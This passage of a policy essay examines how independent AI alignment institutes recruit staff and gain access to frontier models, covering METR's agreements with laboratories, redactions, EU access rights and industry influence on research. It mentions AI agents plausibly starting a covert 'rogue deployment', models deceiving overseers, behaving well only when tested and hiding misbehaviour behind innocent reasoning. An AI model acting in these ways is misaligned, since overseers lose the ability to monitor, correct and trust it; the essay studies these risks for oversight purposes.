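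Institutes could easily provide better evidence by publishing how many of the researchers they hired two years earlier are still there, separately for senior and junior staff, and what kind of employer the others joined. Such figures might identify individuals in a small team, but an organisation with 100 technical staff could publish them without much difficulty.

Independent organisations also compete with each other for researchers. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other organisations. It doesn't currently plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and worries that this could reduce opportunities for them. If every new institute did the same, they would hire experienced people from each other and none of them would train new ones.

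### Designing for departures

Some institutions plan for researchers to leave. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation based in Heidelberg, normally appoints group leaders for five years. It can extend the appointment by four years after a review, and most group leaders have to leave when the extension ends. EMBL usually hires them early in their careers, gives them funding and access to shared equipment, and expects them to take what they have learned to universities and institutes elsewhere.

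EMBL's nine-year term limit lets it move into new fields without waiting for anyone to retire, whereas the Max Planck Society usually has to wait. The term is also long enough for a difficult theoretical project.

EMBL's system depends on departing researchers being able to find jobs elsewhere. Biologists can apply to hundreds of universities and research institutes. Alignment researchers have far fewer independent employers, so an institute that made all its researchers leave after nine years might end up training staff for frontier laboratories. A term limit would work better if universities agreed in advance to create posts for departing researchers.

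How long people stay before the limit also matters. An institute with $N$ researchers who stay for an average of $T$ years loses $N/T$ of them a year. If each replacement takes $L$ years to become fully useful, $NL/T$ are still learning the job at any given time. For 100 researchers who each need six months to learn the job, the numbers are as follows.

| Average stay | Departures a year | Still learning at any time |
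|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 25 |
| 4 years | 25 | 12 or 13 |
| 9 years | 11 | 5 or 6 |

Lengthening the average stay from two years to four frees about 12 people for research, while going from four to nine frees only about seven more. An institute that can't compete on pay should therefore focus on preventing very early departures. It could, for example, promise researchers funding for a full four-year project or pay a bonus at the end of the third year.

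Fast recruitment helps too, because more work is lost the longer a post stays empty after someone leaves. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the UK institute wants to hire expect to go from application to first day in about a week. The commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, normally requires fair and open competition. It let the institute make a small number of exceptional appointments within agreed limits, provided candidates went through several technical and behavioural interviews. It monitored the results and then allowed more. Such exceptions give a department specialist skills for a fixed period, so they suit people who don't want a career in government.

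**Joint appointments** let a researcher work for two institutions. Fraunhofer directors are usually also professors, and the safety group leaders in Tübingen have posts at both the ELLIS Institute and a Max Planck institute. Gal kept his post at Oxford while he was the UK institute's research director. A joint appointment lets a professor take a risk on a new institute without giving up a permanent job, and recruit students for it. The disadvantage is divided attention, which is especially a problem for anyone managing urgent tests.

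**Secondments** send an employee to another organisation for a limited time, after which they can return to their old job. The UK institute takes people on secondment as well as hiring them directly. A metrology institute, for example, could lend an alignment group a specialist in measurement uncertainty for a year, and the specialist would return with an understanding of AI agents. Staff seconded from frontier laboratories would bring the most up-to-date knowledge of how companies train their models, which isn't available in published papers. But a secondee who plans to return to OpenAI would be a poor choice to evaluate OpenAI's next model.

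### Testing a future employer

Permanent employees may have a similar conflict of interest if they hope to work for a frontier laboratory. An evaluator who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years might describe a fault in its model more gently, perhaps without noticing.

There is evidence for this worry from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, so the examiners probably weren't just joining firms whose inventions they admired. The leniency also lowered the quality of the patents granted, judging by citations.

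Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem to behave differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively than those who didn't. A likely reason is that law firms want to hire people who have proved to be formidable opponents. The study also found limited signs of leniency.

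An SEC lawyer wins cases in public, where many firms can notice, while a patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that hardly anyone but the applicant follows. Alignment researchers are more like the lawyer when they publish careful reports on dangerous faults, because rival laboratories, universities and governments can all see how good the work is, and more like the examiner when they send confidential findings to a single company.

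An institute can therefore reduce the problem by publishing as much as it can under the researchers' own names. Where findings must stay confidential, it could give the final judgement to people who are unlikely to want a job at a laboratory, such as professors with permanent posts. Waiting periods between jobs would also help. Britain already has rules on the jobs senior officials take after leaving government, which the Civil Service Commission reviewed in November 2026. But long waiting periods would put off some of the best applicants, who may want to keep the option of joining a laboratory even if they never use it.

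## Access to frontier models

A researcher who chooses an independent institute over a frontier laboratory gives up access to models as well as pay. The laboratory's employees can study its newest models before anyone else, look up how colleagues trained them and ask those colleagues what went wrong. Outsiders start with whatever the laboratory sells to the public. To see more, they need the laboratory's consent, a legal right to access or a model they can download.

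### Six levels of access

Anyone can send prompts to a released model through its public interface and read the answers. This is enough for many kinds of measurement, including Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, and for theorists who want a model's help with a proof. But the company can change the model in the middle of a study, and its safeguards make some results ambiguous. If a model doesn't write malware when asked, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the skill or whether a filter or its training to refuse prevented it.

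An **interface without safeguards** lets researchers measure abilities that safeguards would otherwise hide. The company turns off its filters and, ideally, supplies a version of the model that it hasn't trained to refuse. Control research also needs these measurements, because a plan for containing a model has to allow for everything the model could do.

A **view of the model's reasoning** means access to the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces before its answer. Users often see only a summary. The raw text is valuable for research on deception because it may include a remark that the model is being tested or a plan to cheat on the test. It is good evidence only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a model could produce an innocent-looking chain of thought and still misbehave.

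**Fine-tuning** lets researchers train the model further on their own examples. They can use it to build model organisms or look for hidden abilities. If a short round of training brings out a skill that the model had failed to show, the model probably had most of that skill already. A company can offer fine-tuning through an interface without handing over the model.

Access to a model's weights lets researchers read and change its internal activity, which much interpretability research requires. It also lets them repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anyone who copies the weights keeps the model permanently, so a laboratory that agreed to share them would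 probably insist that outsiders work on the laboratory's machines.

**Internal documents and staff** can explain how a model came to behave as it does. OpenAI's employees used this kind of information to trace the goblins to a reward. Outsiders also need it to check a company's claims about its own safety, because many of those claims concern training, monitoring and how employees use the model.

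A researcher can have one kind of access without the others. Anyone can download an open-weight model without knowing how it was trained, and an evaluator can read a company's internal data without using the model. An institute that wants "deep access" should therefore list the access that each of its research questions requires.

### From informal pilots to published criticism

Outside access to unreleased models mostly depends on the developer's consent. METR has published unusually detailed accounts of its agreements with laboratories, which show how much the terms have changed since 2023.

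METR began as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and tested early versions of GPT-4 and of Anthropic's Claude. People later described this work as an audit, which METR denied. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories, and was under no formal expectation that its results would affect the release. OpenAI didn't let the team fine-tune GPT-4 or test the final version, though it conceded in its report on the model that both would be needed to judge the model's dangerous abilities reliably.

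By October 2025 METR was reviewing a company's reasoning as well as its models. To review Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic redacted some of the material, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance.

An evaluator that depends on a laboratory's consent for access can still criticize it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating its own research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before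 automating it fully. Anthropic later gave METR more access, so at least one laboratory can tolerate public criticism from an evaluator it could have dropped.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very robust.

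METR assessed companies rather than single models, and designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals instead of before each release. This design suits alignment better than pre-deployment access because a laboratory's staff may use a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and a model that deceives its overseers could do damage during that time.

The companies also had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. But METR had first written a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts in it METR could publish. Until a company had approved any of these facts, it could withdraw without the public finding out.

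The report is harder to interpret because companies can leave without public notice. Four companies appear in it, but readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and left. If companies with worse findings are more likely to leave, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole. Publishing a list of every company that joined at the start would largely solve this problem, though some companies might then never join.

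METR openly acknowledged that needing the companies' goodwill affected what it published. It contested redactions only when they seemed important enough, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons matters for research because comparing laboratories is one of the few things that an outsider can do and a laboratory can't. If one company's training method produced a more deceptive model than another's, METR's restraint would make the difference harder to see.

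### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR staff became embedded evaluators at Anthropic under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR had previously sent people into laboratories for shorter projects. Its *Updates* page lists a three-week project at Anthropic, published in March 2026, and another three-week project at OpenAI, which a METR employee did with someone from Redwood Research.

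Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. According to EconoTimes, they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto its findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what belongs in them. Anthropic says some facts about its safety work could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive, so it prefers to show them to evaluators who then publish reasoned conclusions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish, so a new institute can't assume it will get METR's terms.

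Anthropic compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The daily work may well be similar, but the law places examiners in banks, so a bank can't remove them. Anthropic has set 15 December 2026 as the target date for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their access, funding and independence.

### What Anthropic removed

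On 5 November METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year's work for one person, and included some fifteen interviews. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and METR used them mostly to analyse data.

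METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is a broader right than the October announcement might suggest. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

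METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to include a table in the report of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. They still can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

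Even METR staff outside the project relied on the public report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, drew far-reaching conclusions from it but noted that she had neither worked on the project nor seen the unredacted version. Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British parliament, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* and refused to hand over the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

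Access nevertheless gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. The private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, as Brinsa recounts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written after METR had seen the private version and much other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. But it added that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which someone with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect.

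The November study used records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models. METR did test an early version of one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, under a separate, unpaid agreement for pre-release testing. For that test, METR had an interface to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text, which METR then approved (METR, 2026). An evaluator can therefore have several agreements with the same laboratory at once, each with different rules about what it may see and publish.

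| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do to the results |
|---|---|---|
| Early tests of GPT-4 and Claude | Early model versions, without fine-tuning of GPT-4 | Keep them secret |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and company information | Withhold non-public facts or leave silently |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Veto publication or redact any part |
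| Study of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff | Redact any non-public information |
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | An interface and some company information | Review and edit the text |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Redact within defined categories |

A company's formal rights over a study are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review of its misalignment risks, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Anthropic had fewer rights over the study of research speed, yet that study lost most of its best evidence. The subject matter probably explains the difference, since a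 review of a written argument contains few secrets, while data on what makes research faster would be useful to competitors.

Confidentiality rules can obstruct alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour through its training. An outsider who traced deceptive behaviour to a particular reward would have to describe the reward, and a rival could learn from the description. An independent institute should agree with the laboratory on how to handle such cases before the work starts. For example, they could agree that the institute may always publish the nature of a fault and how to test for it, even if the training method that caused it stays secret. A second evaluator could also examine the unredacted evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether it agrees, so that readers have two judgements instead of one.

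### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessment mainly as running evaluations on frontier models to confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims.

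Using four organisations makes OpenAI less dependent on any one evaluator's methods and blind spots. But research often leads somewhere unexpected, and an assessor that finds strange behaviour outside its agreed scope may need a new agreement before it can investigate. Anthropic's arrangement looks more flexible, although Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests during METR's study.

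On paper, Anthropic's defined categories limit redactions more than OpenAI's general right to remove confidential information, but the actual limit depends on how Anthropic interprets those categories. OpenAI's right to request a delay is weaker than a veto, but a delay can still do harm, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has replaced the model.

### The cost of keeping secrets

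An institute that gets non-public access has to change how it works. METR has six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the people who evaluate a model can see what it produces. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which model it is. Each evaluation gets its own secret copy of the code. Staff must also avoid confirming that they lack access to a model, which METR says would help others work out who has it.

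These rules make sense for an evaluator, but they would hinder an institute built on open discussion. A theorist might be able to explain an odd result if a colleague mentioned it over lunch, but the rules forbid mentioning it. METR's staff must also base any general comments about laboratories on public information. Access to confidential information may therefore leave an expert less free to take part in public debate.

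Security is a further burden. METR had two notable incidents in the first eight months of 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information. A university department with a few alignment researchers would struggle to match METR's precautions, which include at least one security audit a year and software that controls what can run on every staff computer. A larger institute could build a separate secure group for work on non-public models and leave everyone else free to discuss their work.

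### When a government closes access

Government pressure may stop a laboratory from sharing a model it wants to share. In July 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later, the administration asked both companies to hold back new models from the UK AI Security Institute.

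*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House wanted the United States to review the models first, partly "because they're American companies". Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives a more specific reason, which is that American officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. This concern has some basis, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous before people have fixed them, and each additional organisation with access makes a leak more likely. But the British institute is one of the organisations best able to find such flaws, so keeping it out also had a security drawback.

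On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as a softer stance towards international work on AI safety.

For a team that tests models before release, a 17-day interruption could cover the whole period in which its findings might affect the launch, though it would hardly matter to someone two years into a study of how training shapes a model's goals. The institute had also lost access on another occasion. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

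The episode is a warning for any European institute, even one on good terms with the laboratories. It would need permission from the company and, in effect, from the American government, and no contract with the company can secure the government's permission. The institute could reduce the damage from losing access by planning its most important projects around models it already has, and using early access for work that can wait or be dropped.

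### Access by right in the European Union

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. It can do this if the company's documents aren't enough to establish whether it complies with the Act, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

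Article 92 could in principle provide every level of access that alignment research needs, but only to answer a regulator's questions. An institute can't invoke it, though the Commission could appoint the institute's researchers as experts to study questions the Commission chooses. METR says it already provides technical assistance to the AI Office, so the two have at least some experience working together.

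The Act also has a gap for internal models, which alignment researchers would most like to examine. According to its recitals, the duties for models don't apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory could argue that this exception covers a powerful model it uses only for research. METR has warned since early 2025 that models can be dangerous before their release.

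The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules only since August 2026, and it doesn't seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. The power may still have an effect, because a company has more reason to cooperate with the Commission's requests if it knows the Commission could demand access to its model.

Laboratories can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its chapter on safety and security requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. A signatory can skip this if the model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards,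 and the chains of thought, where these are available.

The Code turns two of the levels of access that METR had to negotiate for into a general expectation. It also limits how long a company can delay publication of findings and protects evaluators who act in good faith from legal retaliation. But companies still choose the evaluators, and signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. METR and Apollo run the sort of pre-release tests the Code calls for, but both did so before it existed, so these tests are weak evidence that the Code has changed anything.

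### A precedent for researchers

The closest European precedent for giving researchers their own right of access is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks.

A researcher applies to the national regulator, not the platform. The application must show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data and will publish the results free of charge. It must also disclose who funds the work and explain why the project needs this data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must suggest another way to provide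 what the researcher needs, and the regulator decides.

Applied to frontier models, this procedure would take the final decision about secrecy away from the laboratory. Anthropic could still argue that a fact was too sensitive to share, but it would have to convince a regulator. The procedure would also let the researcher choose the question, unlike Article 92. METR and the universities would probably qualify, but Apollo Research might have difficulty now that it is a company with a product to sell.

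The Digital Services Act also has weaknesses as a precedent. It became law in 2022, but researchers could not apply for non-public data until the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, and three years is a long time in AI. Enforcement has so far concerned a simpler right in the same article, access to data already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted such data.

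A model is also harder to share safely than a dataset. Leaked user data seriously harms the people it describes, but leaked weights could let anyone permanently remove a frontier model's safeguards. A version of Article 40 for AI would therefore need supervised work at the laboratory or in a secure government facility. It might start with lower-risk levels of access, such as raw reasoning and fine-tuning through an interface, which alone would support a good deal of research on deception.

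### Working without permission

Researchers can use open-weight models without anyone's consent. OpenAI describes its open-weight models as customisable and showing their full chain of thought, so a download provides four of the six levels of access: a model with removable safeguards, its reasoning, fine-tuning and the weights. Neither OpenAI nor a government can take the files back once researchers have them.

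Such models are well suited to questions about methods. Researchers can test whether a probe finds a hidden fault, whether suppressing a model's awareness of a test changes its behaviour, or whether a training method makes models more honest. They can also compare models from several developers and publish everything.

How much they miss by not having the newest closed models depends partly on the lag. For cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's figures were a lag of four to seven months and a doubling of task length every five months. If that rate held throughout, the open models could manage tasks of between

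$$2^{-7/5} \approx 0.38 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{-4/5} \approx 0.57$$

times the length that the best closed models could. Where a closed model could reliably finish an hour's work, an open one would manage about 23 to 34 minutes. This is a modest handicap for most experiments, though the true gap is larger because laboratories have internal models that are ahead of their released ones.

Hacking ability is also a poor measure of what alignment researchers lose. Two models can be equally good at finding software flaws while only one of them deceives its users, because their developers rewarded different behaviour. So although open models' hacking ability lags that of closed models by half a year, their alignment problems may differ from those closed models had half a year ago.

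### Small analogues of frontier models

One proposal for addressing this difference is that laboratories release small analogues of their frontier models. A laboratory would train a much smaller model with the same methods, including the same kinds of data and rewards, and publish its weights. Ideally it would also publish the versions saved during training and a description of the rewards. Outsiders could then study how the laboratory's training methods shape a model, and not only how another company's model turned out.

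In the goblin case, for example, a small model trained with the same reward for the Nerdy style might have picked up the same habit. Researchers with its saved versions could have seen when the goblins first appeared, then retrained the model without the reward to check whether the goblins went away. That experiment is cheap on a small model. If training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, an analogue with 1% of the computing would cost a few million, and a laboratory probably trains models of that size anyway while preparing a larger one.

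The main obstacle is secrecy, because the details that make an analogue faithful are the ones competitors want most. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep such information from rivals. A laboratory could publish the weights without the data and rewards, but outsiders would again have a model whose training history they don't know. It could also lend the complete analogue to a few institutes under confidentiality terms. This would be less risky than giving them the frontier model, but access would again require the laboratory's consent.

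Findings from small models may not apply to frontier models, a scientific problem that no access agreement can solve. A small model may be unable to detect that it is being tested, in which case it can't show whether a larger model behaves well only when tested. It may also have faults that disappear with size. A laboratory could help by releasing analogues of its frontier model in three or four sizes, so that researchers could see whether a fault grows or shrinks with size. They could then predict how the frontier model will behave, and the laboratory could test the prediction and publish the result. Unless it did, nobody outside the laboratory would know whether the trend continues in the frontier model.

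Outsiders can't use open-weight models or analogues to answer questions about a particular frontier model and the company that runs it, such as whether the newest model is deceiving its overseers, which reward caused a fault in it, or how much of the company's research it already does. For those questions they need the model itself, the company's records and people who are free to explain them.

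## Independence from industry

A company that supplies outsiders with models, records and explanations can influence how they use this material, usually without having to bribe anyone or give orders. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds honest scientists whose methods already suit it and otherwise leaves them alone. The money helps these scientists publish and win promotion, so their methods spread. For example, drug companies once supported cardiologists who judged heart drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Several drugs did this very well, but a large trial later found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

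The companies didn't need to decide what those cardiologists studied, how they studied it or what they published. So a whole field can drift towards an industry's interests while each project in it remains independent.

### The effect of money on results

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. The medical review network Cochrane published *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), which covers 75 papers comparing manufacturers' drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reached a favourable conclusion, about two-thirds of the manufacturers' studies would.

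Companies probably prefer to sponsor trials of products they expect to succeed, which could explain part of the difference. It wouldn't explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their results less closely. These studies didn't look worse on the usual checks for bias, and they did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The influence probably came through choices that such checks don't cover, like comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

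A test for deception in AI models could give misleading results if it used only situations the developer had already trained the model to handle. A reviewer could check every calculation and still find nothing wrong.

Funding also affects what universities produce. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Tania Babina and four co-authors linked grant records from 22 American universities to patents, publications and careers. They studied researchers whose narrow field suddenly and temporarily lost a large share of its federal funding, and compared changes in their output with changes in other fields. After a cut, researchers got more money from companies, but not enough to replace what they had lost. They published fewer papers, and the lost papers tended to be more basic and of higher quality. They founded fewer high-tech companies and produced more patents, but these patents were of lower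 quality and more often belonged to private firms.

Alignment researchers rarely patent anything, so the result on patents may not apply to them, but the loss of basic, openly available work would matter a great deal. A university that replaces a public grant with money from a frontier laboratory should expect its research to change.

### Free tokens, missing data and silent contracts

Even small in-kind gifts may influence the people who accept them, though they look more innocent than money. Colette DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched the prescriptions of almost 280,000 American doctors with records of what drug companies had given them. Doctors who had accepted a single meal, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. This doesn't prove that the meals changed what doctors prescribed, because drug companies may invite doctors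 who already like their products.

Free use of a frontier model is valuable, and a group that builds its experiments around one company's models has a practical reason to stay on good terms with that company. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, shows how to disclose such support. It lists access to OpenAI products in 2026 at a value of $120,000, so readers can compare the gift with the programme's other income.

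Researchers also depend on AI companies for tools. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft, under human direction. It discloses this, but readers would struggle to notice if a model had slanted the text slightly in its maker's favour.

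When a company supplies the data, outsiders may be unable to check it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a dataset from Meta that left out nearly half of the users with known political preferences. Academics had already written several papers using it before anyone discovered the omission. There is no sign that Meta left these users out on purpose. In a separate study of the 2020 American election, Meta ran 63 temporary measures against harmful content while academics were measuring the platform's effects, and the first papers didn't mention them. A frontier laboratory could similarly tighten its monitoring of AI agents while an evaluator is watching.

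Readers cannot easily tell when a company controls publication. Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) obtained the protocols of 44 industry-initiated drug trials that a Danish ethics committee had approved in the mid-1990s. Forty of the protocols restricted the researchers' right to publish, and in half of the trials the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting papers mentioned these restrictions. METR did well by this standard in November 2026, when it stated at the top of its study that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence.

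### Friends and future employers

Evaluators may also go easy on people they know. Yuyan Guan and colleagues (2016) studied auditors who had attended the same university as an executive of the Chinese listed company they audited. These auditors were more likely to give a favourable opinion, and their clients were more likely to correct their profits downwards later. If the auditors had merely understood these companies better, their clients should have needed fewer corrections.

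Patent examiners have favoured firms that later hired them, which suggests that a possible future employer can have a similar effect. METR uses a checklist from AEF-1, an independence standard for AI evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that someone who left the developer last month, or who expects to join it next month, can answer "no".

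Bak-Coleman reports, citing METR's own disclosures, that one evaluator on the November study of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. METR's checklist correctly recorded that nobody on the study worked for Anthropic, and readers could find out about the talks only by looking beyond the checklist. Medical journals and professional societies generally ask for more disclosure than AEF-1 does. The journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

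AEF-1 is also lenient about evaluators' ties to a developer's competitors. It bars an evaluator that the developer controls but doesn't expressly bar one that a rival controls, although the evaluator must disclose any shares a rival holds in it. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. An investment doesn't imply control, and Goodfire may do excellent work, but a harsh finding about OpenAI would benefit one of Goodfire's investors.

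### Auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment avoids many of the alternative explanations that observational studies leave open. The law required each plant to hire an auditor, who measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

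The regulator and the researchers changed the rules for two years for about half of the plants, chosen at random. They assigned each plant an auditor by lottery and paid the auditor from a central pool, with a fixed fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then revisited some of the plants to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

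Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported values lay just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same period and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement was not just a result of selecting honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it the most.

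Better incentives led the auditors to file true reports and resulted in cleaner air. Since the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. An institute that copied only the central pool would have no evidence that the pool works alone.

### The certificate on the PIP implants

The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can go wrong when a manufacturer pays its inspector. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved PIP's quality system under EU law, but PIP secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

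TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The records would probably have exposed the fraud, because PIP bought far less of the approved silicone than it needed for the implants it sold.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a product might not meet the requirements. The court left national law to decide when a certifier must compensate patients, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim. French courts issued conflicting rulings for years. In 2021 an appeal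 court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company maintained that PIP had deceived it.

The case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. PIP worked hard to hide the silicone, and a public inspector who announced each visit might have missed it too. But manufacturers could choose among competing certifiers, so a certifier that did much more than the law required risked losing clients. The EU has since required surprise audits for such products at least once every five years.

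A certifier of AI models could fail in the same way if the laboratory decided when the certifier visited and what it saw. Laboratories would find it harder to prepare for an evaluator who works inside them every day, which is a good argument for embedding evaluators even if they get no additional documents.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

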